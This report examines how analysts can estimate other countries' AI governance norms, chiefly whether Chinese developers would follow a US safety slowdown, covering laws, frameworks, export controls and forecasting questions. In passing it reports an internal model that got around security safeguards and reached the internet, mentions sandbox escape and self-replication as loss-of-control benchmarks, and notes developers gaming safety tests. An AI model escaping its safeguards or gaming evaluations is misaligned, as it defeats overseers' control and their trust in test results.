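# Estimating how other countries will govern AI: the uncertainty and what it does to forecasts and coordination

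## What it means not to know another country's AI governance norms

AI governance covers the laws, official policies, technical standards and company practices that shape how people develop, test, release and restrict AI. It differs between jurisdictions, which are territories that make and enforce their own rules, such as China, the European Union or a US state. Most frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train models at or near the current best, work in the United States or China. Their decisions about risk affect people everywhere, yet people in one country usually have only a rough idea of what developers and officials in the other will do.

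If frontier developers in country A slowed down for safety reasons, would those in country B do the same? The rest of this report uses this question as a concrete example of the problem.

Until recently this was hypothetical. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask for a halt to training. On 30 November Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

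Within days, senior Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the idea of a general slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But Gao also said that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and in 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that self-improving AI would end in catastrophe unless people built sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, treats that paper as an early sign of concern among China's most influential scientists. Gao does not set the training schedule at Alibaba or DeepSeek, so his remark is evidence of the kind of advice Beijing is getting and only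 indirect evidence of what Chinese developers will do.

### Four things that "taking safety seriously" can mean

A governance norm is a settled expectation, written or not, about how AI should be developed, tested, released or restricted. One example is the expectation that developers check, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A country can have this norm without a law requiring the check, or have such a law even though nobody expects developers to comply.

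An organisation's safety culture is how far it puts safety first in what it does, including when that requires sacrifice. The sacrifice matters because almost any company will take a precaution that requires none.

A government's regulatory attitude is how ready it is to bind AI developers, and for which harms. People often overlook the second part. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes early, and it required safety evaluations. But Sheehan explains that those evaluations served to prevent the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic or social rights. An observer who counted rules would have rated the regulator as strict without learning anything about its view of catastrophic risk.

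An actor's priorities are how it ranks its goals when they conflict. Two governments can agree about a danger and still act differently because one ranks something else higher. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* describes China as consistently raising digital inequality, capacity building and fair access to AI, while much of the international debate has focused on frontier risks. Chinese policy advisers also often repeat an old party phrase: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone who believes that can sincerely worry about losing control of AI and still put catching up with the United States first.

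### Said, enacted, practised

Evidence about a country's AI governance norms comes from what people say (speeches, declarations, essays, strategy papers), what governments enact (laws, binding regulations, enforcement decisions), and what developers do (which tests they run, what they hold back, how long they wait). These three kinds of evidence diverge in every major jurisdiction, and in different directions.

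China's stated norms have included concern about loss of control since at least 2023, when President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain always under human control. China has not yet enacted a comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. As for practice, Sheehan observed in 2024 that university groups did much of China's technical safety research and that the leading companies published relatively little, unlike their US counterparts. That observation is more than two years old. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a more recent hint, referring to evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush models out, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable ones in-house for months.

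The United States shows nearly the opposite pattern. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that "every month counts" with a lead of six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Federal lawmakers have left most regulation to the states. Yet two leading US companies delayed training, which an analyst in Beijing who had read only the White House plan would not have predicted.

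Europe has the most enacted AI law. The EU has a general AI law, the AI Act, but few frontier developers to apply it to, and just €1 billion has been allocated to enforcing and implementing it, according to Chatham House. The UK government pledged AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting US investment, so its stated policy went further than the law it enacted.

These gaps arise because it is easier to make a statement than to pass a law or change what developers do. A law needs agreement among bodies with different goals, and a company that delays a training run loses revenue and market position. When the layers conflict, practice therefore deserves the most weight in predicting what developers will do next year. But practice is also the hardest layer to observe and the easiest to reverse, since a company can drop a voluntary waiting period in an afternoon, without the legislative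 vote needed to repeal a statute.

### A country is not one actor

Different bodies within a state can hold different views, but claims like "China will not slow down" and "America wants to win" treat the state as having one mind. The table lists the main bodies and what each controls.

| Jurisdiction | Body | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House | Federal policy, export controls, talks with other states |
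| | Congress | Federal statutes, including any that would override state law |
| | States | Their own AI laws |
| | Companies | Training schedules, testing, release dates |
| China | Party leadership | Overall priorities and the ranking of goals |
| | Cyberspace Administration | Rules for AI services offered to the public |
| | Industry ministry | Industrial policy and support for the sector |
| | Foreign ministry | China's position in international talks |
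| | Standards bodies | Technical requirements that give general rules their detail |
| | Companies | Training schedules, testing, release dates |
| European Union | Commission | Proposals for EU law, enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| | Member states | Votes on EU law, much of its enforcement at home |

The disagreements are significant. In one week of September 2026, just after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese party newspaper Global Times, presented these statements together. Views also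 differ within companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought a coordinated slowdown was necessary for survival. It also described labs and policymakers who feared that slowing alone would let China take the lead.

A foreign analyst's view of China's AI norms can depend heavily on which government body they follow. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Over the following year the Cyberspace Administration issued rules on algorithms and deepfakes that dealt with online content. An analyst following the ministry would have concluded that the government was beginning to worry about losing control of AI, while one following the regulator would have concluded that it was focused on censorship. Neither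 could have known whether the top leadership agreed with the ministry's committee until Xi adopted nearly the same wording two years later. Sheehan adds that several parts of the Chinese state compete to lead on AI, and that senior academics there often have more influence on policy than their US counterparts, while company executives have less.

The French and German governments successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Anyone who treated the first proposals in Brussels as "the European attitude" would have overestimated how much regulation the member states were willing to impose.

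The practical rule is to start with the act in question and identify who can perform or compel it. For delaying a training run, that is the company or a body with real power over it. Everyone else matters only if they can influence the company or that body.

### Why outsiders know so little

Secrecy is the first reason these norms are hard to know. Chatham House argues that, outside China's state-directed labs, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI in opaque and largely unregulated settings. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold what their systems can do and security reasons to hide vulnerabilities. Regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to check, so they rely on whatever information or access companies volunteer. A foreign observer of country B is therefore trying to learn something that B's own government may not know.

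Language is another source of error. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and writers use it for anything from runaway AI to the policing of political content. In July 2024 the party leadership called for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version of a major policy document. Sheehan inferred the likely meaning from where the clause appears. It is in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while concerns about AI-generated content appear in a different section. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though which ones remained unclear. Few people outside China can do this kind of reading, and nothing in a machine translation shows that it is needed.

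Outsiders also learn about AI governance in China through a small number of people. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, gives a formal platform to well-connected figures. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites warnings from Yao, Xue and a third scientist, Yi Zeng, as grounds for optimism. The warnings are real, but Yao and Xue also co-wrote a prominent 2023 paper on extreme risks with Western scientists, Yao signed the statements of the main dialogue between Chinese and Western researchers, and Xue moderated the December panel in Hong Kong. An analyst who counts each appearance as separate evidence will be far too confident, since much of it comes from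 the same few people.

Much of what outsiders read about Chinese AI governance was also written for a foreign audience. An article in China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, argued that it is better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety. Global Times, also in English, quoted experts who called the American slowdown debate an attempt to contain China. Neither text shows what officials tell Chinese developers. Signing an international declaration is also weak evidence of how a country governs AI at home. Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks at the UK's 2023 summit, but it placed no new requirements on anyone, and Beijing had a separate reason to sign because it did not want to be left out of international talks.

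American texts mislead Chinese readers too. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged Washington to tighten chip controls so that democracies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A reader in Beijing who knows that paper has some reason to suspect the motives behind the company's later call for restraint, and Amodei's essay itself recommends keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible. But not every Chinese reader drew the hostile conclusion. An analysis from Fudan University described an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause in neutral terms and said the proposal was pragmatic in arguing that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

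Finally, norms can change faster than anyone can study them. In 2023 several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the open letter calling for a pause on models beyond GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. In December 2026 some of China's most senior advisers spoke against slowing down. In 2023 Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, but by his own account he changed his mind over a few months in 2026. Any estimate of another country's norms therefore needs a date, and one from last year may be of very little use.

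### A different uncertainty from capability

Not knowing what another country would choose is different from not knowing what it could do. Outsiders are uncertain about technical capability too, but they can measure it. The research group Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months for the time that US companies hold models back before release. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, where the leading US model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Estimates of the US advantage in computing power range from about 16 to 1, which ChinaTalk takes from the Institute for Progress, to 9 to 1, in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Analysts can narrow some of these disagreements within days by running a new Chinese model on the same tests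 as an American one, but they have no such test for a country's willingness to slow down.

ChinaTalk's article addresses almost exactly the running question, and answers it by looking at what Chinese labs are capable of. It argues that they gain a great deal from following closely behind US labs, partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If US labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This helps answer whether Chinese developers could keep going at the same speed, but not whether they would choose to.

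If US developers slow down and Chinese progress then slows too, Chinese developers may have come to share the concern about safety, lost the leader they were following, or run short of chips. Chip shortages are already happening. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that new US export restrictions would slow training of the company's Hunyuan models and delay updates. All three causes could look the same on a chart of model performance. To tell them apart, an observer has to find a developer that has the chips to go faster and see whether it does.

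Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who judge Chinese AI mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole landscape. People can make the same mistakes about governance by treating a party document that calls for AI oversight as evidence that the oversight exists, or by assuming that one cautious company is typical.

### Turning the vague question into ones that can be checked

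"Does China take AI safety seriously?" has no answer that two people could bet on. It leaves out who would do what, and by when, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree on every fact and go on disagreeing. The remedy is to name an actor, an act and a date. With China as country B, and December 2026 as the starting point, one question for each layer might read:

- Said: will the party's Central Committee or the State Council publish, by 31 December 2027, a document that gives loss of human control as a reason to delay training or releasing a model?
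- Enacted: will the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, publish by 31 December 2027 a draft law obliging developers to run dangerous-capability tests before release (tests of whether a model could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could evade human control)?
- Practised: will Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai announce by 30 June 2027 that it has postponed a training run or a release by at least a month for safety reasons?

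A yes to one of these is compatible with a no to the others, so a single overall verdict would hide the differences. But questions this precise can produce wrong answers. A company that quietly delays a model for safety would count as a no on the practice question, and a company short of chips might claim a safety motive to save face. The forecaster can reduce the risk of accepting a false safety claim by first checking the company's access to computing power. Quiet delays are harder to account for, so a series of noes is weaker evidence than it appears.

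The running question also contains a condition, so a forecaster should give the practice question two probabilities, one supposing that US developers keep up their delays and one supposing that they resume at full speed. If the probabilities are 10% and 8%, American restraint hardly affects Chinese behaviour. If they are 35% and 8%, it may have a large effect, although some common cause, such as a serious accident, could also lead developers in both countries to slow down. An analyst in Beijing can do the same in reverse, asking whether Anthropic will start pre-training its next model before 1 March 2027, or whether Congress will override state AI safety laws by the end of that year.

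### Who needs the answers

Forecasters need to estimate other countries' norms because a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability, depends on the fastest jurisdiction. Suppose that US developers would reach some level in January 2029 and Chinese developers in August 2029. A one-year governance delay in the United States, meaning that rules or voluntary restraint postpone the date there by a year, moves the US date to January 2030. If Chinese developers carry on as before, the world reaches that level in August 2029, seven months later than it would have without the US delay. If they slow by five months or more, the world reaches it a full twelve months later. To choose between these results, a forecaster has to estimate Chinese norms and also how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, which this example leaves out.

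A negotiator needs to know another country's AI governance norms to decide what to ask for, what to offer and whom to ask. If Chinese developers would slow down anyway, the United States would waste any concession it made to get them to do so. If they would not, a US slowdown offered in the hope that China will follow may give up part of the US lead and gain nothing in return. The negotiator must also judge what checks the other side would accept. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that each country send human auditors to monitor the other's frontier labs, and predicts that China would have a strong incentive to agree if AI had become destabilising enough and the United States had slowed first. Chatham House holds that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. The two disagree largely about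 how much danger Chinese leaders would have to see before they ranked it above secrecy.

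## Reading laws, official frameworks and their enforcement

Governments publish their laws, so official texts are the cheapest evidence about another country's AI norms. They are also easy to misread, because a statute, a draft and a committee's advice can look much alike in translation. A reader can avoid most errors by putting the same questions to every text:

- Who issued it? A legislature's statute commits more of the state than a ministry's rule, and a standards committee's guidance commits less than either.
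- Does it bind anyone yet? News reports often describe drafts, strategies and laws with a later start date as if they were already in force.
- Whom does it bind? It may be the company that trains a model, the company that offers it to the public, an exporter, or an employer who uses it.
- Which harms does it name? Rules against fake videos and rules against runaway systems both count as AI regulation.
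- What has anyone enforced? A fine, a withdrawn product or a blocked deal shows more about a regulator than the penalties clause.

If a law or official framework applies to training, names a harm grave enough to justify delay, and comes from a body that has already made large companies do something they disliked, it is good evidence that developers would slow down. Few meet all three conditions.

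### China: rules for services, guidance on losing control

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services that the public uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) lists measures that the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued on generative AI services in 2023, labels for synthetic content in 2025 and human-like chatbots in April 2026. The 2023 measures exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model for a year before the measures apply.

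In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of China's new chatbot rules. Chinese regulators can evidently make the largest developers withdraw a product. They did so here to protect users, and it is unclear whether they would use the same power over a training run.

In China, loss of control appears mainly in official frameworks. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Research institutes and companies helped to write the latest version, released on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

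The wording on loss of control in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has become stronger. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, version 1.0 said it was impossible to rule out that AI would one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle about preventing loss of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape human prediction and control. But it also calls innovation and development the first priority.

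None of this is binding on developers. Carnegie Endowment pointed out that version 2.0 was not binding, though it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and version 3.0 comes from the same committee in the same form. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the form was chosen because the Cyberspace Administration was in no hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and could keep its influence through yearly updates. Legislators have been cautious too. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but placed no new obligations on developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI.

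Some evidence supports Carnegie's idea of a preview. Version 2.0 sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 then invited experts to help draft a national standard for classifying AI applications. In May 2026 three agencies issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and asked developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. That would be a significant change, although a requirement to block an agent's bad behaviour would not oblige developers to delay training.

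Another official-looking source seems to contradict the framework. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance. According to AI Safety in China, it did so because it considered the risk unlikely to materialise soon. CAICT's own testing addressed a nearer danger, the use of coding models in cyberattacks, and found that most of the models tested lacked adequate safeguards.

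The two documents are compatible, because TC260 described what could happen and CAICT ranked what officials should work on first. CAICT's ranking predates version 3.0 and should change if CAICT's judgement about timing changes. The ranking is more useful for a forecast of the next year or two, because it shows which work officials should put off when their time is limited.

### The October 2026 export controls

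On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says exporters have had to register any export of the listed technologies since that date, including transfers already under way. The bans on six AI technologies and the licensing requirements for 17 others are only proposals. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the final scope as undecided on 1 December.

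The proposed bans cover, among other things, models trained on what China calls core data, agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence, and AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, notes that the technical benchmarks for the malicious-code ban include self-replication and escaping sandboxes (sealed environments for testing software). Researchers associate both abilities with loss of control.

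The licensing rules matter more for frontier developers. An exporter would need a licence for a model's weights, source code or training methods if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety.

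ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), using data from Epoch, found that four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters, but the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of the computing threshold. The top-ten condition is the broadest, because rankings differ and a model could qualify on one narrow measure.

Press summaries can blur such details. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size threshold as applying to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the size threshold and important data as separate entries, so a large model trained on ordinary data would also need a licence. The newspaper's wording makes the draft seem much narrower than it is.

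But the draft has large exceptions. etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation that foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and paid online access. Companies could also get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source or to run it on their own cloud servers abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) confirms that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain.

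The ministry says it aims to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but some observers suspect a more commercial motive. According to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), Reuters had reported official meetings about such controls in July. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* wrote that it was not yet clear whether the talk of controls reflected worry about AI's behaviour or fear of technology leaking abroad. ChinaTalk's analysts sort the entries into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect the state, and place frontier models in the first group. They also note that the registration rule applies when a Chinese company changes to foreign ownership. It would therefore cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, an agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities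 had to reverse that purchase through an investment review.

Automatic licences for open-source releases fit poorly with both explanations. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and releasing it reveals much of the design to rivals. The most likely reading is that Beijing wants its models to spread abroad and has not yet decided how much risk it will accept for that. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicted a graded system of rules for such models, and the registration data would help officials design one.

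The draft has little direct bearing on whether Chinese developers would slow down, because it does not limit training or domestic release. Alibaba could build the models it announced in September, with five to ten trillion parameters, and offer them in China without an export licence. ChinaTalk adds that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to release large models quickly, before the final rule takes effect. A forecast that treated the draft as a restraint on Chinese AI would therefore get the direction of its short-term effect wrong.

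### Binding and voluntary rules elsewhere

Several other jurisdictions do place duties on companies because they train powerful models. The table lists the main duties, taken from the texts of the laws and, for South Korea, also from the decree that implements its law.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | General-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
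| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers' frontier models | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
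| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Above 10^26 operations, with separate rules for high-impact uses | Assess and reduce risks | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The EU has the strongest of these powers on paper. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They cover foreign developers who offer models in the EU. The largest Chinese models, trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, would pass the law's compute threshold. The code of practice that accompanies the law lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess.

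But the Commission's powers are only four months old, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A lack of fines so far would therefore be weak evidence of leniency. The EU's decision to postpone other parts of the Act is more informative. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The rules on general-purpose models kept their schedule, but a foreign reader who saw only "EU delays AI Act" might think that frontier developers had been given more time.

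In the United States, AI rules differ by level of government. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. But California's law has bound the largest frontier developers since January 2026, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

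State laws vary in their targets too. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, also in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. It binds many more companies than California's statute does, but it doesn't regulate how anyone trains a frontier model. Even the California and New York laws let developers set the pace of training. Developers can comply by publishing a plan, following it and reporting what goes wrong. These laws would make a dangerous training run more visible to American officials but wouldn't stop it.

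The federal government can still act abruptly. RANE reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. It later lifted the restrictions, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. An administration that opposes general AI regulation was therefore willing to restrict leading models at once when it saw a security threat. Counting federal AI statutes would not have revealed this willingness, and the reversal suggests that such an order is weak evidence of settled norms.

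The UK has no frontier AI law. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. Even so, the UK's AI Security Institute has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference. The institute's access to unreleased models depends largely on developers' cooperation. A legal database would make the UK look indifferent to risks that the institute tests for.

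South Korea's AI Basic Act entered into force in January 2026 and covers very large models, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Japan's national AI law is meant to promote the technology and carries no penalties. Neither law gives a frontier developer much financial reason to wait.

### What *anquan* does to a comparison

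Anyone comparing these texts with Chinese ones again has to deal with the two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". On the cover of Framework 3.0, the official English title translates *anquan* as "Safety", while the English name of the committee below it translates the same word as part of "Cybersecurity".

A translator who always chooses "safety" makes Chinese policy look closer to Western worries about AI than it is. A reader may then mistake a rule on filing content algorithms with the regulator for a precaution against runaway systems. If the translator always chooses "security", the passages about loss of control sound like state surveillance or defence policy, and the reader may skip them.

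The export draft is a current example. The commerce ministry's first reason for it was to keep AI technology *anquan kekong*. The Straits Times translated this as "safety and controllability", which suggests worry about what AI might do. But foreign companies have known the phrase for a decade as "secure and controllable", from Chinese technology rules that they saw as favouring domestic suppliers. The first translation is defensible because the rest of the ministry's statement mentions cyberattacks, hostile groups and human control of AI, but a reader who saw only the phrase could not tell which meaning was intended.

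Chinese readers have a similar problem with English texts. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a sharper focus on crime and national security. Both names translate naturally into the same Chinese words, so a translation can hide the change. The practical remedy in either direction is to leave *anquan* untranslated on a first reading and write down which harm each clause describes.

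Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences. They gathered laws, executive orders and strategies from the United States, the EU and China for 2023 to 2025. A program then moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which policy terms appeared together. For two terms x and y, the strength of association was

NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

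Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 1 means the terms always appear together, and 0 means they appear together no more often than by chance. Guo and Zhang also looked for the term linked to the most other terms. The last two columns below come from the window counts in their tables.

| Texts | Most connected term | Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Score | Windows with that word | Of these, also with "safety" |
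|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | high risk | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | risk | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | *anquan* | stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

From these and similar patterns, Guo and Zhang conclude that each jurisdiction governs a different thing under the same name: the EU certifies products, the United States tunes systems to perform reliably, and China keeps a piece of social infrastructure stable. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was the only term that directly connected technical words such as "model" and "data" with political ones such as "society". The researchers call this mismatch between jurisdictions "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments cannot overcome it, even if all sides want to coordinate.

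These associations call for caution because some appear to rest on very few uses of a word. The window moves one word at a time, so a word that appears once falls into 15 consecutive windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, so the strongest American association apparently rests on a single use. The Chinese link with stability rests on about nine uses. Only the European link rests on many uses, with 83 mentions of health. The American texts also included a 2023 executive order by President Biden that his successor revoked in January 2025.

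The finding about *anquan* agrees with what translators report and with the framework's own cover. The claim that coordination is structurally blocked goes well beyond what word counts can show. Regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing have all since used the amount of computation used in training to decide which models to cover, and California and China chose the same threshold. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese ministry said it had consulted international practice. Officials who disagree about what safety means can evidently agree on which models to cover. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts record an ideal that daily administration may not match.

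### Scoring countries' readiness

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. The organisation is based in Beijing, and its secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration. Yi Zeng, one of the scientists whose warnings MIRI cited, led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's own staff. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as foreign bodies such as the French group SaferAI. The assessment's findings therefore come partly from the community that a foreign analyst of China wants to understand.

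The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a law existed or whether a regulator had acted. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". The assessment covers institutions as of 31 August 2026 and leaves out military AI.

Countries did best on standard-setting, where 16 of the 24 reached the top two tiers. Only six did so on reporting incidents and near misses. Five did so on controlling deployment, which includes being able to suspend or withdraw a system, so by this measure few governments had reliable arrangements for stopping a dangerous model.

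The researchers gave no country an overall score or rank, and they asked readers not to treat the sample as a ranking. The assessment therefore doesn't show that China governs AI better or worse than the United States. The researchers also recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so secretive countries may score worse than they deserve.

The criteria matter more than these cautions for anyone who wants to predict restraint. To reach the top tier for laws and policies, a country needs:

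- cross-sector AI rules and binding duties on general-purpose, generative or frontier models;
- rules on synthetic content;
- a national strategy and ethical principles;
- a penalty or other decision about a specific AI product.

A government could meet all of these by regulating chatbots and fake videos and fining one app, without having any rule against loss of control. Some questions on testing and safeguards also count what companies publish about their own models, so one unusually open developer could improve a country's score without any government action.

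### Why counting rules misleads

The same weakness is worse in simpler indices. The OECD's policy database records national strategies and initiatives, and Stanford's AI Index has counted laws whose text mentions artificial intelligence. Both are useful for finding documents but measure restraint poorly, partly because legislative habits affect the total. China's regulators write a separate set of measures for each application, whereas the EU put most of its rules into one act, so a count could rank China above the EU for that reason alone.

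A count of AI laws includes laws that promote AI as well as laws that restrict it, so Japan's statute counts as much as California's. The count does not fall when a government postpones a duty. In a federal country, dozens of state laws on hiring or fake images can raise the count without affecting any frontier developer. Governments that want AI everywhere may write more rules than others, because schools, hospitals and banks will not adopt a technology until it is clear who is liable for it.

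A more useful record would list each time an authority delayed, restricted or reversed something an AI company wanted to do, along with the harm it cited. Several cases from the past year would qualify. Chinese regulators got human-like agents withdrawn to protect users, and Chinese authorities undid the sale of Manus to keep technology under national control. The US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models for national security and then relented. In each case, the government was able to make a leading company comply within weeks or months, but it did not order a developer to stop or slow a training run.

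## Judging developers' safety practice from outside

Where governments let developers set the pace of training, forecasting restraint in another country mostly means forecasting what a handful of companies will do. Outsiders rarely get to question the people who run these companies, so they have to infer a company's safety culture from what it publishes, whom it hires, how its models behave and when it releases them. Companies know that regulators, customers and foreign rivals are watching, and they can produce some of this evidence with almost no effort.

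### Which evidence is hard to fake

A costly signal is an act that would not be worth faking for an actor who lacked the stated intention. The table ranks the main evidence about developers from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | How a careless developer could produce it | What would make it more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Write vague thresholds and interpret them later | Examples of decisions that the policy changed |
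| Safety team | Move existing staff under a new name | A known computing budget and the power to stop a release |
| The developer's own test results | Choose easy tests, or try only half-heartedly to draw out dangerous abilities | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Independent tests of a model | Train the model to do well on familiar tests | New tests, run without the developer's filters |
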